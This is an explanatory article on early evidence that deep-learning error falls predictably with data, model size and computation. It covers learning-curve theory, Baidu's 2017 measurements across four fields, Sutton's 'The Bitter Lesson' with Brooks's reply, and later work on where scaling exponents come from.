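# Early evidence that deep learning improves predictably with scale: Hestness 2017, Rosenfeld 2019 and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

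## Learning curves and what was known before 2017

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates the error of a trained neural network to the number of its parameters (N), the amount of its training data (D) or the computation used to train it (C). A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs match a set of examples. Scaling laws became widely known in January 2020, when researchers at OpenAI published several for language models. Three works from 2017 to 2019 had already done much to form the expectation behind them, that larger networks trained on more data would keep improving along regular curves. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured how error changed with the amount of training data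 in four fields. In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues found a formula that predicted the errors of larger networks from those of smaller ones. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that, over the history of AI, the methods that make use of more computation have proved the most effective.

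Learning curves, which plot error against the amount of training data, predate all three works. Theorists had been deriving them since the 1960s, and engineers had been using them to plan experiments since at least the early 1990s.

### The terms

Suppose a network has learned to recognise handwritten digits from D labelled images. Its generalization error is its average error on new images, which researchers estimate using images held out of training. A learning curve plots this error against D. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) average the error over many training sets of the same size, because a single set can be unrepresentative. Papers on neural networks often also use "learning curve" for a plot of error against training time, which Viering and Loog call a training curve.

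When answers are either right or wrong, the error can be the percentage that are wrong. For networks that output probabilities, the usual measure is cross-entropy, often just called the loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the test examples. The unit is the nat, and lower is better. A network that always gives the correct answer a probability of one half scores 0.69 nats, and one that gives 1,000 classes equal probability scores ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

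Many learning curves look like power laws, which have the form error = B/D^β, where D is the amount of training data and B and β are constants. On logarithmic axes the curve is a straight line, and β is its steepness. Multiplying the data by a given factor always removes the same fraction of the error, and a larger β means a larger fraction. Halving the error takes four times the data if β is 0.5, but 1,024 times the data if β is 0.1, which may be more than anyone can collect.

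A power law of this kind cannot continue to zero error on a noisy task. Some test images are mislabeled, for example, and some sentences could continue in several ways. Adding the irreducible error, E, to the power law gives error = E + B/D^β. On logarithmic axes, this curve is nearly straight at first and then flattens.

Fitting such a formula to measurements is much easier than extrapolating it, or using it to predict the error at a value of D outside the measured range. A flexible formula can follow the known points closely and still go wrong immediately beyond them, so Viering and Loog advise holding back some points of the curve as a test. Fitting and extrapolation can also favour different formulas. Viering and Loog describe a study of decision trees (a simpler kind of learner) on 121 data sets, which scored formulas only on points already measured. At least one formula fitted well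 in 86 cases, and of those, an exponential was best in 64 and a power law with a floor in 13. But when Gu and colleagues compared formulas by extrapolation, the power law with a floor did best overall.

### A coin as the simplest learner

Hestness and colleagues work through a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which a learner estimates the probability that a fair coin lands heads. The learner counts the heads in D flips and divides by D. Its error is the distance between that estimate and the true value of 0.5.

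Two flips have four equally likely sequences. Two of them (both heads, both tails) give an error of 0.5 and the other two give no error, so the average is 0.25. For any even number of flips D, the same counting gives an average error of C(D, D/2)/2^(D+1), where C(D, D/2) is the number of sequences with exactly half heads. For large D this is close to 1/√(2πD). The average error is about 0.040 after a hundred flips and about 0.020 after four hundred. The exponent is 0.5, so four times the data halves the error, and each further decimal place of accuracy requires a hundred times as many flips.

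This happens because chance deviations partly cancel. In D coin flips, the typical surplus of heads or tails grows only as √D, so its share of the flips shrinks as 1/√D.

### What theory predicted

Much of the theory of the early 1990s derived how error falls with the number of training examples, D, for idealised learning machines. In *Four Types of Learning Curves*, Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992) used an averaging approximation from statistical physics to sort the curves at large D into four types. If the training labels are free of noise and exactly one setting of the parameters is correct, error falls as 1/D. If a whole region of settings is correct, it falls as 1/D². With noisy labels, the error of a machine that always gives the same answer to the same input falls as 1/√D. The error of a machine that answers with some randomness approaches a floor, and the excess above that floor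 falls as 1/D.

The task of finding a cut-off point on a line helps explain the first type. Labelled points on either side narrow down where the cut-off can be. With D random points, the width of the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D, and a machine can misclassify only new cases that fall in that gap.

Amari (1993), in *A universal theorem on learning curves*, proved a more general result for noise-free machines that sort inputs into two classes. Whatever the architecture, the cross-entropy approaches N/D, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples, so the exponent is always 1. The formula gives no reason to expect larger machines to do better, because if two machines can both represent the right answer, the larger one needs proportionally more data to reach the same cross-entropy.

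With noisy labels, Amari and Murata found in the same year that a standard fitting method reaches a cross-entropy of about E + N/(2D). For the coin, N is 1 and E is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, the lowest possible for a fair flip. The excess over this floor is about 0.005 nats after 100 flips and 0.00125 after 400. The exponent is now 1 instead of 0.5, even though the learner is the same, because excess cross-entropy grows with the square of the estimate's distance from the true probability. Exponents depend on the measure of error as well as the task, so comparisons between studies that measure error differently need care.

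A second line of theory sought upper bounds on the error after D examples, which were also often power laws. But these bounds assumed that some available model fits the data perfectly, or that the data far outnumber what the model could memorise, and Hestness and colleagues judge them usually loose or even vacuous for real applications. Viering and Loog add that the bounds cover the worst possible source of data, which may differ at each D, whereas a real learning curve comes from one fixed source and can fall much faster than the bound. For example, if two equally common classes lie far enough apart, a learner that copies the label of the nearest known example errs only when all D examples came from the wrong class. The probability of this is 1/2^D, which falls exponentially and therefore faster than any power law.

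So theory before 2017 made power laws plausible but not inevitable, and its exponents depended on assumptions that real networks violate. More explanations have appeared since. In *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, Novikov (2026) attributes the curve's shape mainly to how often rare situations occur, and warns that three different mechanisms produce curves with indistinguishable shapes.

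### Early measurements

Around 1993, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had a practical need for extrapolation. Training one network on a full database of handwritten digits could take three weeks, and picking the best candidate on a small sample was risky, since the classifier that leads at 10,000 examples may fall behind at 15,000. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues proposed predicting the whole curve from its early part, which takes less compute to measure. They modelled the error on new examples as E + B/D^β and the error on the training examples as E − B/D^β, where D is the number of training examples. The sum of the two errors is constant at 2E, and their difference, 2B/D^β, is a straight line on logarithmic axes. Fitting a line to each at moderate D therefore gives E, B and β.

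They tried this first on simple classifiers and then on a modified version of LeNet, a well-known digit-reading network. After training on about 12,000 digits, they predicted that the new network would make less than half the errors of the old one at 60,000. The error measured after the full training agreed well with the prediction. This was true extrapolation, though only over a factor of five and on one kind of task. The exponents lay between 0.5 and 1, as expected from theory. They were smaller for harder tasks, as judged by the error floor, but this pattern had no explanation.

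Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested much larger values of D. At Microsoft Research, they studied the task of choosing between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any well-edited text already contains the correct choices, so they could collect a billion words of training data, a thousand times the largest earlier training set, without labelling it by hand. They trained four kinds of learner on growing portions of this data and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of D, up to the full billion words.

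Earlier researchers had some reason to stop at a million words. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill plotted accuracy up to that size on a linear axis, and the curve appeared to level off. When they extended it to a billion words, the worst learner with about 20 million words beat the best with one million. A very simple learner that was among the best at a million words was the worst at a billion. They did not fit a power law to these results, but they concluded that the field might do better to spend money on data than on algorithms, an early form of an argument that later became common. They attributed 57 percent of the mistakes one learner still made after a billion words to contexts too rare in the training text, which more data could fix. Another 42 percent came from contexts that the learner's inputs could not resolve, however much data it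 had.

The first of these results from a large deep network came from speech recognition. In *Deep Speech 2*, a Baidu project, Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues (2015) trained a network of 68 million parameters on random samples drawn from 12,000 hours of transcribed English and measured the share of words it got wrong. They reported a power law, with about 40 percent less error for each tenfold increase in data, and inferred that more labelled speech would bring further gains. A power law plus a constant fits their figures at least as well, because the first tenfold increase cut the error by 53 percent and the second by 39 percent, whereas a pure power law would give the same percentage each time. The table compares the measurements with a pure power law, drawn through the last point using the reported 40 percent, and with a power law plus a constant, using an exponent of 0.46 and a constant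 of 5.6.

| Hours of speech | Measured word error (%) | Pure power law (%) | Power law plus constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 23.5 | 29.2 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 12.1 | 11.6 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 120,000 | none | 5.1 | 6.6 |

Between 1,200 and 12,000 hours, the formulas are within half a percentage point of each other. At ten times the data, they differ by 1.5 points, or nearly a quarter of the predicted error. A formula with three adjustable numbers can easily fit five points, so the second formula's closer fit proves little. The constant may also be unrelated to noise in the speech. Amodei and colleagues held N fixed in this experiment, and a network of fixed size eventually runs out of capacity. In a separate comparison where they varied the size, the error fell from 10.59 percent with 18 million parameters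 to 7.73 percent with 100 million.

The largest vision study before Baidu's produced a different formula. For *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues used 300 million web images that Google had labelled automatically, with about a fifth of the labels wrong. They first trained networks on 10, 30, 100 or 300 million of these images, then trained them further on smaller standard data sets for finding objects in pictures and outlining them. Performance grew with the logarithm of D, so each tenfold increase in images added about the same number of points to the score. Larger networks gained more. Using all 300 million images instead of the usual one million improved object detection by 3 points for a 152-layer network and by 1.87 points for a 50-layer one. In an earlier study, performance had levelled off at 100 million images,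 and Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks had been too small.

Viering and Loog rightly doubt the logarithmic formula. The score cannot pass 100 percent, but a logarithm grows without limit, so the formula must fail somewhere. It is also very hard to distinguish from a slow power law over a thirtyfold range of D. An error that falls with an exponent of 0.05 deviates from a straight line in log D by less than 0.4 percent of its starting value, which is far too little to detect with four measurements. The same doubt applies to Banko and Brill's straight lines, which Hestness and colleagues read as a power law in the error.

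### What was missing by 2017

Rosenfeld and colleagues list two other power laws in data from this period, one from Cho and colleagues in 2015 and one from Miceli Barone and colleagues in 2017. But nobody had measured several fields by one method and shown that the same form of curve held in all of them, which is what Hestness and colleagues set out to do. The existing studies could not be pooled as they stood, because some held the network's size fixed and others did not, and one reported error where another reported accuracy. The exponents were also unexplained. A 40 percent cut in error per tenfold increase in data corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22, less than half the smallest value in Amari's scheme, and no theory explained why speech should improve so slowly or whether translation or vision would do the same.

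## 2017: Baidu measures error against training data in four fields

In December 2017, Hestness and colleagues published measurements from training runs that took about 50 years of graphics processor (GPU) time. They applied the same procedure to machine translation, language modelling (predicting the next word or character of a text), image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields, error fell as a power law in the amount of training data, though more slowly than theory had predicted.

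### The procedure

In each field, the Baidu researchers started with a network design that was then among the best on a large data set. They shuffled the data so that any portion would resemble the whole, then cut subsets that roughly doubled in size each time (for example, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 percent of the data) and spanned two to three orders of magnitude. They scored every network in a field on the same held-out validation set.

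They also varied the size of the network, because a network of fixed size runs out of capacity as D grows. On the smallest subset, they searched for the number of layers and units that gave the lowest validation error. For each larger subset, they guessed a range of larger network sizes and tested a sample from it. In most cases they also varied the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many examples go into one step). They plotted the lowest error at each D to get the learning curve, and the size N of the best network at each D to get a second curve for model size.

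For translation, the Baidu team measured how error falls with training data both at fixed network sizes and for the best network at each data size. They trained networks of 17 million and 48 million parameters on up to 4.5 million German–English sentence pairs. At each fixed size, a power law plus a constant fitted the errors closely, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. The constant is the error at which a network of that size runs out of capacity. The curve through the best network at each data size had no constant and an exponent of only about 0.128. Part of the gap between the exponents comes from the formula, because once a constant accounts for some of the error, the remainder has to fall faster to match the same measurements.

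### The exponents

The table gives the exponents for the best network at each D, and the last two columns are calculated from them. With an exponent of 0.066, doubling the data divides the loss by 2^0.066, or 1.047, a cut of about 4.5 percent. Halving the loss takes about 36,000 times as much data, since 2^(1/0.066) is about 36,000.

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent β | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
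|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | wrong word pieces | 0.128 | 8.5% | 220 times |
| Language, by word | cross-entropy | 0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |
| Language, by character | cross-entropy | 0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Images | wrong first guess | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech | wrong characters | 0.30 | 19% | 10 times |

The rows use different measures of error, and the choice of measure affects the exponent, as it did for the coin. For the same image networks, the exponent was 0.309 when only the first guess counted, 0.350 for cross-entropy, and 0.488 when any of five guesses could be right.

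The figure of 36,000 is also an extrapolation. The word models trained on 0.1 to 40 percent of a collection of about a billion words, which is a 400-fold range. Over that range, an exponent of 0.066 lowers the loss by a third. Halving the loss from its value at the smallest subset would take about 90 times as much data as the largest subset, if the trend continued that far.

The best model size, N, grew more slowly than the amount of data, D. N rose as D^0.57 for images, as about D^0.69 for most of the word models, and as D^0.92 for character models trained with Adam, an optimizer (a rule for turning errors into parameter changes). A word model therefore needed about five times the parameters for ten times the text. One pass through the data takes computation, C, roughly proportional to N times D, so C for the word models grows as about D^1.69. At that rate, halving their loss would take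 about 50 million times the computation.

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve of a real application into three regions. With very little data, a network can only guess. Their image networks did no better than chance among 1,000 classes until they had about 25 images of each. With more data, the error falls as a power law, and finally the curve flattens towards the irreducible error. They reached this last region only on toy problems, so they had no direct evidence of where the power law ends on a real task.

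### Could tuning hide a bend?

In several fields, error in the largest runs drifted above the line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to large networks being harder to train well and to some having run out of capacity. The word models began to drift at 10 percent of the data set and the character models at 2 percent. The researchers responded by tuning further. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the tuned word models ended up on the line or just above it. Larger tests were mostly impossible because the networks no longer fitted into GPU memory, and the longest runs already took six weeks.

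This practice could not have produced the straight line by itself, because if a network reaches the line after more tuning, that error is achievable with that much data. It is less clear why some points stayed above the line. Hestness and colleagues expected further tuning to bring them down, but a curve approaching an irreducible error also rises above a straight line. They searched hardest where a point lay too high and had less reason to continue once it reached the line, so the results on smaller subsets may have had more room for improvement. If so, the true curve is shallower than the published one.

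The experiments could easily have missed an error floor. Suppose the word models had an irreducible error equal to 40 percent of their loss on the smallest subset. A curve with that floor and an exponent of 0.131 can start and end at the same losses as the pure power law and never differ from it by more than 2 percent in between. Differences in design and optimizer changed the results by similar or larger amounts. Yet with the floor, halving the loss would take about 850,000 times the data instead of 36,000. The measurements show a nearly straight line over the range tested, but many different curves beyond that range are consistent with them.

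### Do better architectures steepen the curve?

Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better architecture or optimizer lowers the curve without steepening it. Their word models included long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which are recurrent networks that read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Four-layer LSTMs were about 1.5 percent less accurate than two-layer ones, but the slope was the same. Recurrent highway networks, which have different internal connections, had almost the same slope. Among character models, the Adam optimizer gave about 5 percent less error than plain gradient descent, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.094. Two quite different speech networks had exponents of 0.299 and 0.296.

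If this holds in general, engineers can choose the best design on a small data set and expect it to remain the best on a large one, because parallel curves never cross.

But the comparisons were narrow. The language, speech and translation networks all relied on recurrent layers, and the image networks were variants of one design. None was a Transformer, the architecture introduced in 2017 that most large language models now use. A Transformer relates all the words of a passage to one another directly. Hestness and colleagues wrote in their discussion that better architectures "might not improve the power-law exponent", but they stated this without the "might" in their conclusion.

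In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they have since revised, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how LSTMs and Transformers improve with computation. They trained models of several sizes on web text, subtracted an irreducible error of 1.9 nats, and fitted power laws to the lowest loss at each level of computation. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. To halve the loss above this irreducible error, an LSTM would need about 31,000 times the computation and a Transformer about 1,700 times. Within the measured range, the Transformer's advantage in computation grew from a factor of 7.9 to 29.

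Smaller changes had little effect on the slope. These included training with plain gradient descent instead of Adam and removing four post-2017 improvements from the Transformer, which gave an exponent of 0.089. The 2017 finding therefore holds for the kinds of change that Hestness and colleagues tested, but not for the move to a new architecture.

These experiments were small, with at most 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. Epoch AI, a research group, published an essay objecting that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated its results across five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, but they found that changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter could move that estimate as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold, even with the curves held fixed at a measured point. They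 also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better with more thorough tuning, which Transformers have had for years.

Their horizontal axis is computation, whereas Hestness and colleagues plotted data. The closeness of 0.067 here to the 0.066 of 2017 is a coincidence. If the loss is E + A/N^α + B/D^β and C is proportional to N times D, then with the best split between N and D, the loss above the floor E falls as a power law in C with exponent αβ/(α + β). A steeper curve in C can therefore come from a larger α or a larger β. For example, if β were 0.28 for both architectures, an α of 0.088 for LSTMs and 0.139 for Transformers would give the measured exponents. The two architectures would then have equally steep learning curves, as Hestness and colleagues claimed, but Transformers would make better use of extra parameters.

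Newer work has also found differences among Transformers. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested two changes in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. One rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back the output of an early group. The other starts training with a shallower network and copies some of its layers partway through. A standard Transformer needed 1.30 times as much computation as a network with both changes at 10^18 operations, and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. A model with 7.4 billion parameters, trained with eight times the largest amount of computation used in the fit, did slightly better than the fitted curve predicted.

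Chen and colleagues also found that a network with only the first change lost its advantage in slope when they trained it with settings tuned for a standard Transformer. Uneven tuning can therefore hide a difference between exponents, and it could also create one, so the LSTM result needs to be repeated at larger scale with both architectures tuned equally carefully. Recurrence itself may not be the handicap, since *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modernised LSTM reached a lower training loss than Transformers for the same computation.

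### Better data

Hestness and colleagues found nothing that changed the exponent, but they thought better handling of data might. A network has to learn more from each additional example to beat the power law, and they doubted that this was possible without changing the data. They suggested filtering and augmentation, among other methods. The gain could be large in theory. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) describes how a small set of weighted examples can replace a much larger one. In its simulations, replacing D examples with about 16√D doubled the exponent.

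Experiments on real text have mostly measured how far better data shifts the curve. In September 2026 two researchers combined model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations per run. At that largest budget, the newer data cut the computation needed for a given score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. A saving at one budget does not show whether the slope changed. The researchers also suspected that careful data selection matters less for large networks, which have capacity to spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) offers some support for this. It compares large pools of web text with RefinedWeb, a filtered collection, and estimates how much training a network needs before a pool gives a lower loss than RefinedWeb. The only cases where this was not predicted to happen were among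 the smallest networks shown, with 80 million parameters.

### Where the exponents might come from

Hestness and colleagues suspected that the exponents reflect the structure of each field's data, an explanation many later theories share. Language is full of power laws, such as Zipf's law, by which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. If a network learns common patterns first, the patterns it learns from more data are rarer and less valuable. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) sets out the steps from word frequencies to a scaling law but doesn't explain the exponents' values. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) used Zipf's law to derive scaling with network width in a toy model that predicts each word from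 the one before.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted actual values for the exponent. They reasoned that a network can use an earlier word only if its statistical link to the next word can be distinguished from chance. In a collection of simple children's stories, that link weakens with distance as a power law with exponent 0.88, while the chance variation in its estimate shrinks as 1/√D, as in the coin example. The usable distance therefore grows as D^(1/1.76). Uncertainty about the next word falls with usable distance as a power law with exponent 0.325, so the loss should fall with D as a power law with exponent 0.325/1.76, or 0.185. The same calculation gives 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. Both predictions agreed with the learning curves of networks they trained. The theory implies that many deep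 architectures share an exponent set by the data, much as Hestness and colleagues found, but the tests covered links across only a few tens of words.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attribute the exponents to the network and its training instead. Language models use a function called softmax to turn scores into probabilities. As the predictions become confident, the corrections from each training step shrink. The loss above the floor then falls with training time as a power law with exponent 1/3, largely regardless of the data. When a network sees each example only once, training time is roughly proportional to D, so β is also about 1/3. In support, they cite a 2022 DeepMind study of language models, which found 0.28, and a reanalysis that found 0.37. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) extends the argument to the softmax functions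 inside a Transformer. Liu and Gore suggest both accounts may be right, with the data setting the exponent early in training and softmax setting it later.

The 2017 language exponents can't be used to choose between these theories, because Hestness and colleagues fitted them without a floor. In the DeepMind formula, as Gundlach and colleagues give it, the loss of a very large network trained on D word pieces is 1.69 + 410.7/D^0.28, where 1.69 is the floor. A pure power law drawn through the points on that curve at one and ten billion word pieces has an exponent of only about 0.10, rather than 0.28. Exponents for computation are a better test. Liu and Gore's theory predicts 1/6, or 0.167, for networks that divide their computation well between size and data. DeepMind's value was close to this, at 0.154, but the much smaller Transformers of Gundlach and colleagues had 0.093. Liu and Gore expect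 their law to hold only for large, well-trained networks, so the low value may reflect scale. The results of Chen and colleagues are harder to reconcile with fixed exponents, because the gains came from changing the layers of ordinary Transformers that still used softmax.

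## March 2019: Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and the belief that more computation keeps paying

Sutton's (2019) short essay *The Bitter Lesson* addressed two questions that the Baidu measurements had left open: whether anyone could afford a thousand times more computation, and whether using it would beat a cleverer design. Sutton is best known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, but he drew his evidence here from the history of AI.

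Sutton observes that the price of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, so far more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Yet he says most researchers have worked as if the amount were fixed, and have tried to improve their systems by building in what people know about the problem. According to Sutton, this always helps at first, but progress later levels off. The approach can even hold the field back, because systems full of human knowledge become too complicated to make good use of more computation. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies computation through search (trying out many possibilities) and learning. Sutton allows that the two approaches need not conflict in principle, but says they compete for researchers' time. He concludes that general methods based on search and learning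 are the most effective by a large margin, and that researchers should build in only methods that let systems discover things for themselves.

### The four cases

In 1997, a computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching very deeply on special hardware. Most computer-chess researchers had favoured methods based on human understanding of the game, and they objected that brute force was not a general strategy. The program still relied on human knowledge, because learning played little part in it and people had to write the rules it used to evaluate positions.

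Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. Researchers had put great effort into avoiding search by exploiting special features of the game. The programs that succeeded combined search with self-play, in which a program learns to estimate how good a position is by playing against itself, whereas chess programmers had written that judgement by hand.

Sutton's third case is speech recognition. In a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, a statistical method that needed much more computation. Deep learning later used even less built-in knowledge, even more computation and very large training sets. Speech recognition is the case closest to what Baidu measured. In computer vision, neural networks replaced features that people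 had designed, such as edge detectors. Sutton grants that these networks still use convolution and certain invariances, so they keep some built-in knowledge, though less than earlier methods had.

Sutton chose his four cases as prominent examples of the lesson, and in each of them the methods that relied on more computation did better. He does not count the fields in which methods with built-in knowledge stayed ahead, or the general methods that failed despite more computation. Cases chosen this way can show that a pattern recurs, but not how often it fails. Two of the four are board games with exact rules, so a program can easily play millions of games. A robot that learns by trial and error cannot gather experience as easily.

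### Why the argument needs no power law

The essay contains no measured curve, exponent or forecast of error at any level of computation, and a reader can't derive one from it. If a hand-built system stops improving at 10 percent error, a general method overtakes it once its error falls below 10 percent, whether that happens along a power law, in sudden jumps, or on a curve that flattens at 9 percent. Sutton could therefore be right about every contest so far even if the next thousandfold increase in computation barely reduced error.

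Even if a general method's error follows a power law, a rival with more built-in knowledge can stay ahead of it. Suppose the general method's error is C^−0.1, where C is computation in suitable units, and the rival's is 0.8 × C^−0.1. Both improve indefinitely, along parallel lines on logarithmic axes, and the general method always needs 9.3 times as much computation to match its rival. Sutton's conclusion follows only if the rival's curve flattens or is less steep. Hestness and colleagues found roughly parallel curves when they compared network designs, but those designs differed little in how much human knowledge they contained, so the result neither supports nor undermines Sutton's conclusion.

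### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the successes Sutton cited had needed just as much human ingenuity, applied in a different place.

Brooks's first example was convolution. A convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so it can recognise a pattern learned in one corner when it appears in another. For a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, a three-by-three filter has nine adjustable weights, while a layer connecting every input pixel to every output pixel would have about 2.5 billion. Brooks wrote that making a network learn for itself that objects can appear anywhere would increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude. The example is awkward for Sutton because convolution builds in a spatial symmetry, and he lists space and symmetries among the things that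 researchers should not build in.

The best answer is that convolution is a very general piece of knowledge. It encodes that objects can appear anywhere, but nothing about what they look like, and the same design works for animals, tumours and road signs. The first commenter on Brooks's post thought both men were right. Hand-designed image features had lost to learned ones, the commenter wrote, but some built-in knowledge will always help, provided it rules out wrong solutions without ruling out correct ones. Even convolution later proved less necessary than it had seemed. Among its many examples of what scale can do, Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) mentions image models based on the Transformer, which have less built-in spatial structure but competed with the best alternatives.

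Brooks also pointed to the human work in training data. One network for autonomous driving mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they recognise red under different kinds of light. Brooks thought that collecting and labelling enough images to teach a network the same thing built in human knowledge just as much as programming it directly. He made a similar point about the work of designing an architecture and training procedure for each problem. That second point is a weak objection, since Sutton wants researchers to put their ingenuity into methods of learning. The point about data is harder to answer, because even language models, which do without most of the labelling, learn from text that people wrote.

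He also objected that networks needed up to billions of examples where a person might need a handful, that only very large companies could pay for the training, and that chips designed to run trained networks cheaply would tie the hardware to particular network designs. Reusing a trained model partly answers these objections. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, cost millions of dollars to train but could then do many different tasks, and Branwen notes that it produced a hundred pages of text for about 0.4 kilowatt-hours.

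The more serious threat to Sutton's argument is that computation might stop getting cheaper. Brooks cited computer architects who reported that the doubling time for computation on a chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. Sutton says that if computation were constant, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. If prices stopped falling, his four historical cases would still be true, but his advice would hold only as long as someone paid for more machines. Companies have paid for them on a very large scale. According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Spending cannot keep quadrupling every year for long, so it supports Sutton's advice less reliably than the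 falling prices he relied on.

### From history to forecast

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was first author of Baidu's *Deep Speech 2* paper, which reported a power law for speech in 2015. In a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him what the case for scaling now was. Amodei replied that he had held the same hypothesis since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and that Sutton's hypothesis was "basically the same". He also recalled that GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document. OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018, so either the year he gave or his memory about GPT-1 is wrong. If he wrote the document in mid-2018, Sutton's essay followed less than a year later, not the "couple years" he remembers.

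As Amodei describes it, the document held that clever techniques matter little and seven other things matter a great deal: the amount of computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two factors related to numerical stability. This differs from Sutton's essay more than "basically the same" suggests. The list omits search and includes data twice, though Sutton barely discusses data. Amodei's version is also about what will happen when people increase these quantities, though when he first saw the scaling in 2019, he thought the odds that it would lead to extremely capable AI were about even.

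*The scaling hypothesis*, an essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen that a bibliography entry dates to 28 May 2020, connected Sutton's lesson to measured scaling curves. Branwen defends a "strong scaling hypothesis", which holds that once people have found a scalable architecture, they can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. He uses "the Bitter Lesson" almost as another name for this idea, without discussing Sutton's examples or premises. His numbers come from OpenAI's 2020 papers, and he mentions the work of Hestness and colleagues only in passing, as an early scaling paper from Baidu.

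Branwen's main extrapolation uses OpenAI's formula for the loss, 2.57 × C^−0.048, with C in petaflop/s-days (a day's work at 10^15 operations per second). GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.73. With a thousand times more, it gives 1.24. Branwen also guessed that people predict text with about half of GPT-3's loss. To reach that, a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's computation, which would have cost some $10 trillion in 2020. He himself called this extrapolation irresponsible, and the formula has no term for irreducible error.

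Branwen writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so GPT-3 reduced it by only a quarter. If anything, the correction strengthens his case, because the leap in abilities that had impressed him came with a smaller drop in loss.

Branwen also had to connect low loss to intelligence. He reasoned that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common associations, only reasoning and knowledge of the world can remove its remaining errors. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from Sutton's history or from the curves, which predict the loss but not the abilities that come with it. Branwen acknowledged that he knew of nobody who could say what the next models would be able to do.

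### Do language models bear the lesson out?

Sutton himself doubted this in a September 2025 discussion with Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, because these models learn from human text. His 2019 essay already hinted at this concern, since he wanted systems that make discoveries as people do and objected to systems "which contain what we have discovered". A model trained to imitate text absorbs many human discoveries. The supply of such text is also limited, regardless of the price of computation.

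But language models learn grammar and facts through a general method that uses enormous amounts of computation, as the essay recommends, rather than having people write them in by hand. Speech recognisers also learned from recordings that people had transcribed, and vision networks from images that people had labelled, and Sutton counted both as examples of the lesson. Excluding language models because people produced their data would also exclude speech and vision, which are half of his examples. The history of Go programs gives better support for excluding them. The first version of AlphaGo learned from human games before playing against itself, and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed it without using any.

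Patel put a related objection to Amodei, though he warned that it might not be Sutton's own. He argued that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computation, plus custom practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. Amodei agreed that there was a puzzle, since models train on trillions of words and people encounter far fewer, but he guessed that it does not matter. A brain starts with structure from evolution, while a network starts from random numbers, so he places the network's training somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. Once trained, a model can adapt quickly to new material within a long prompt.

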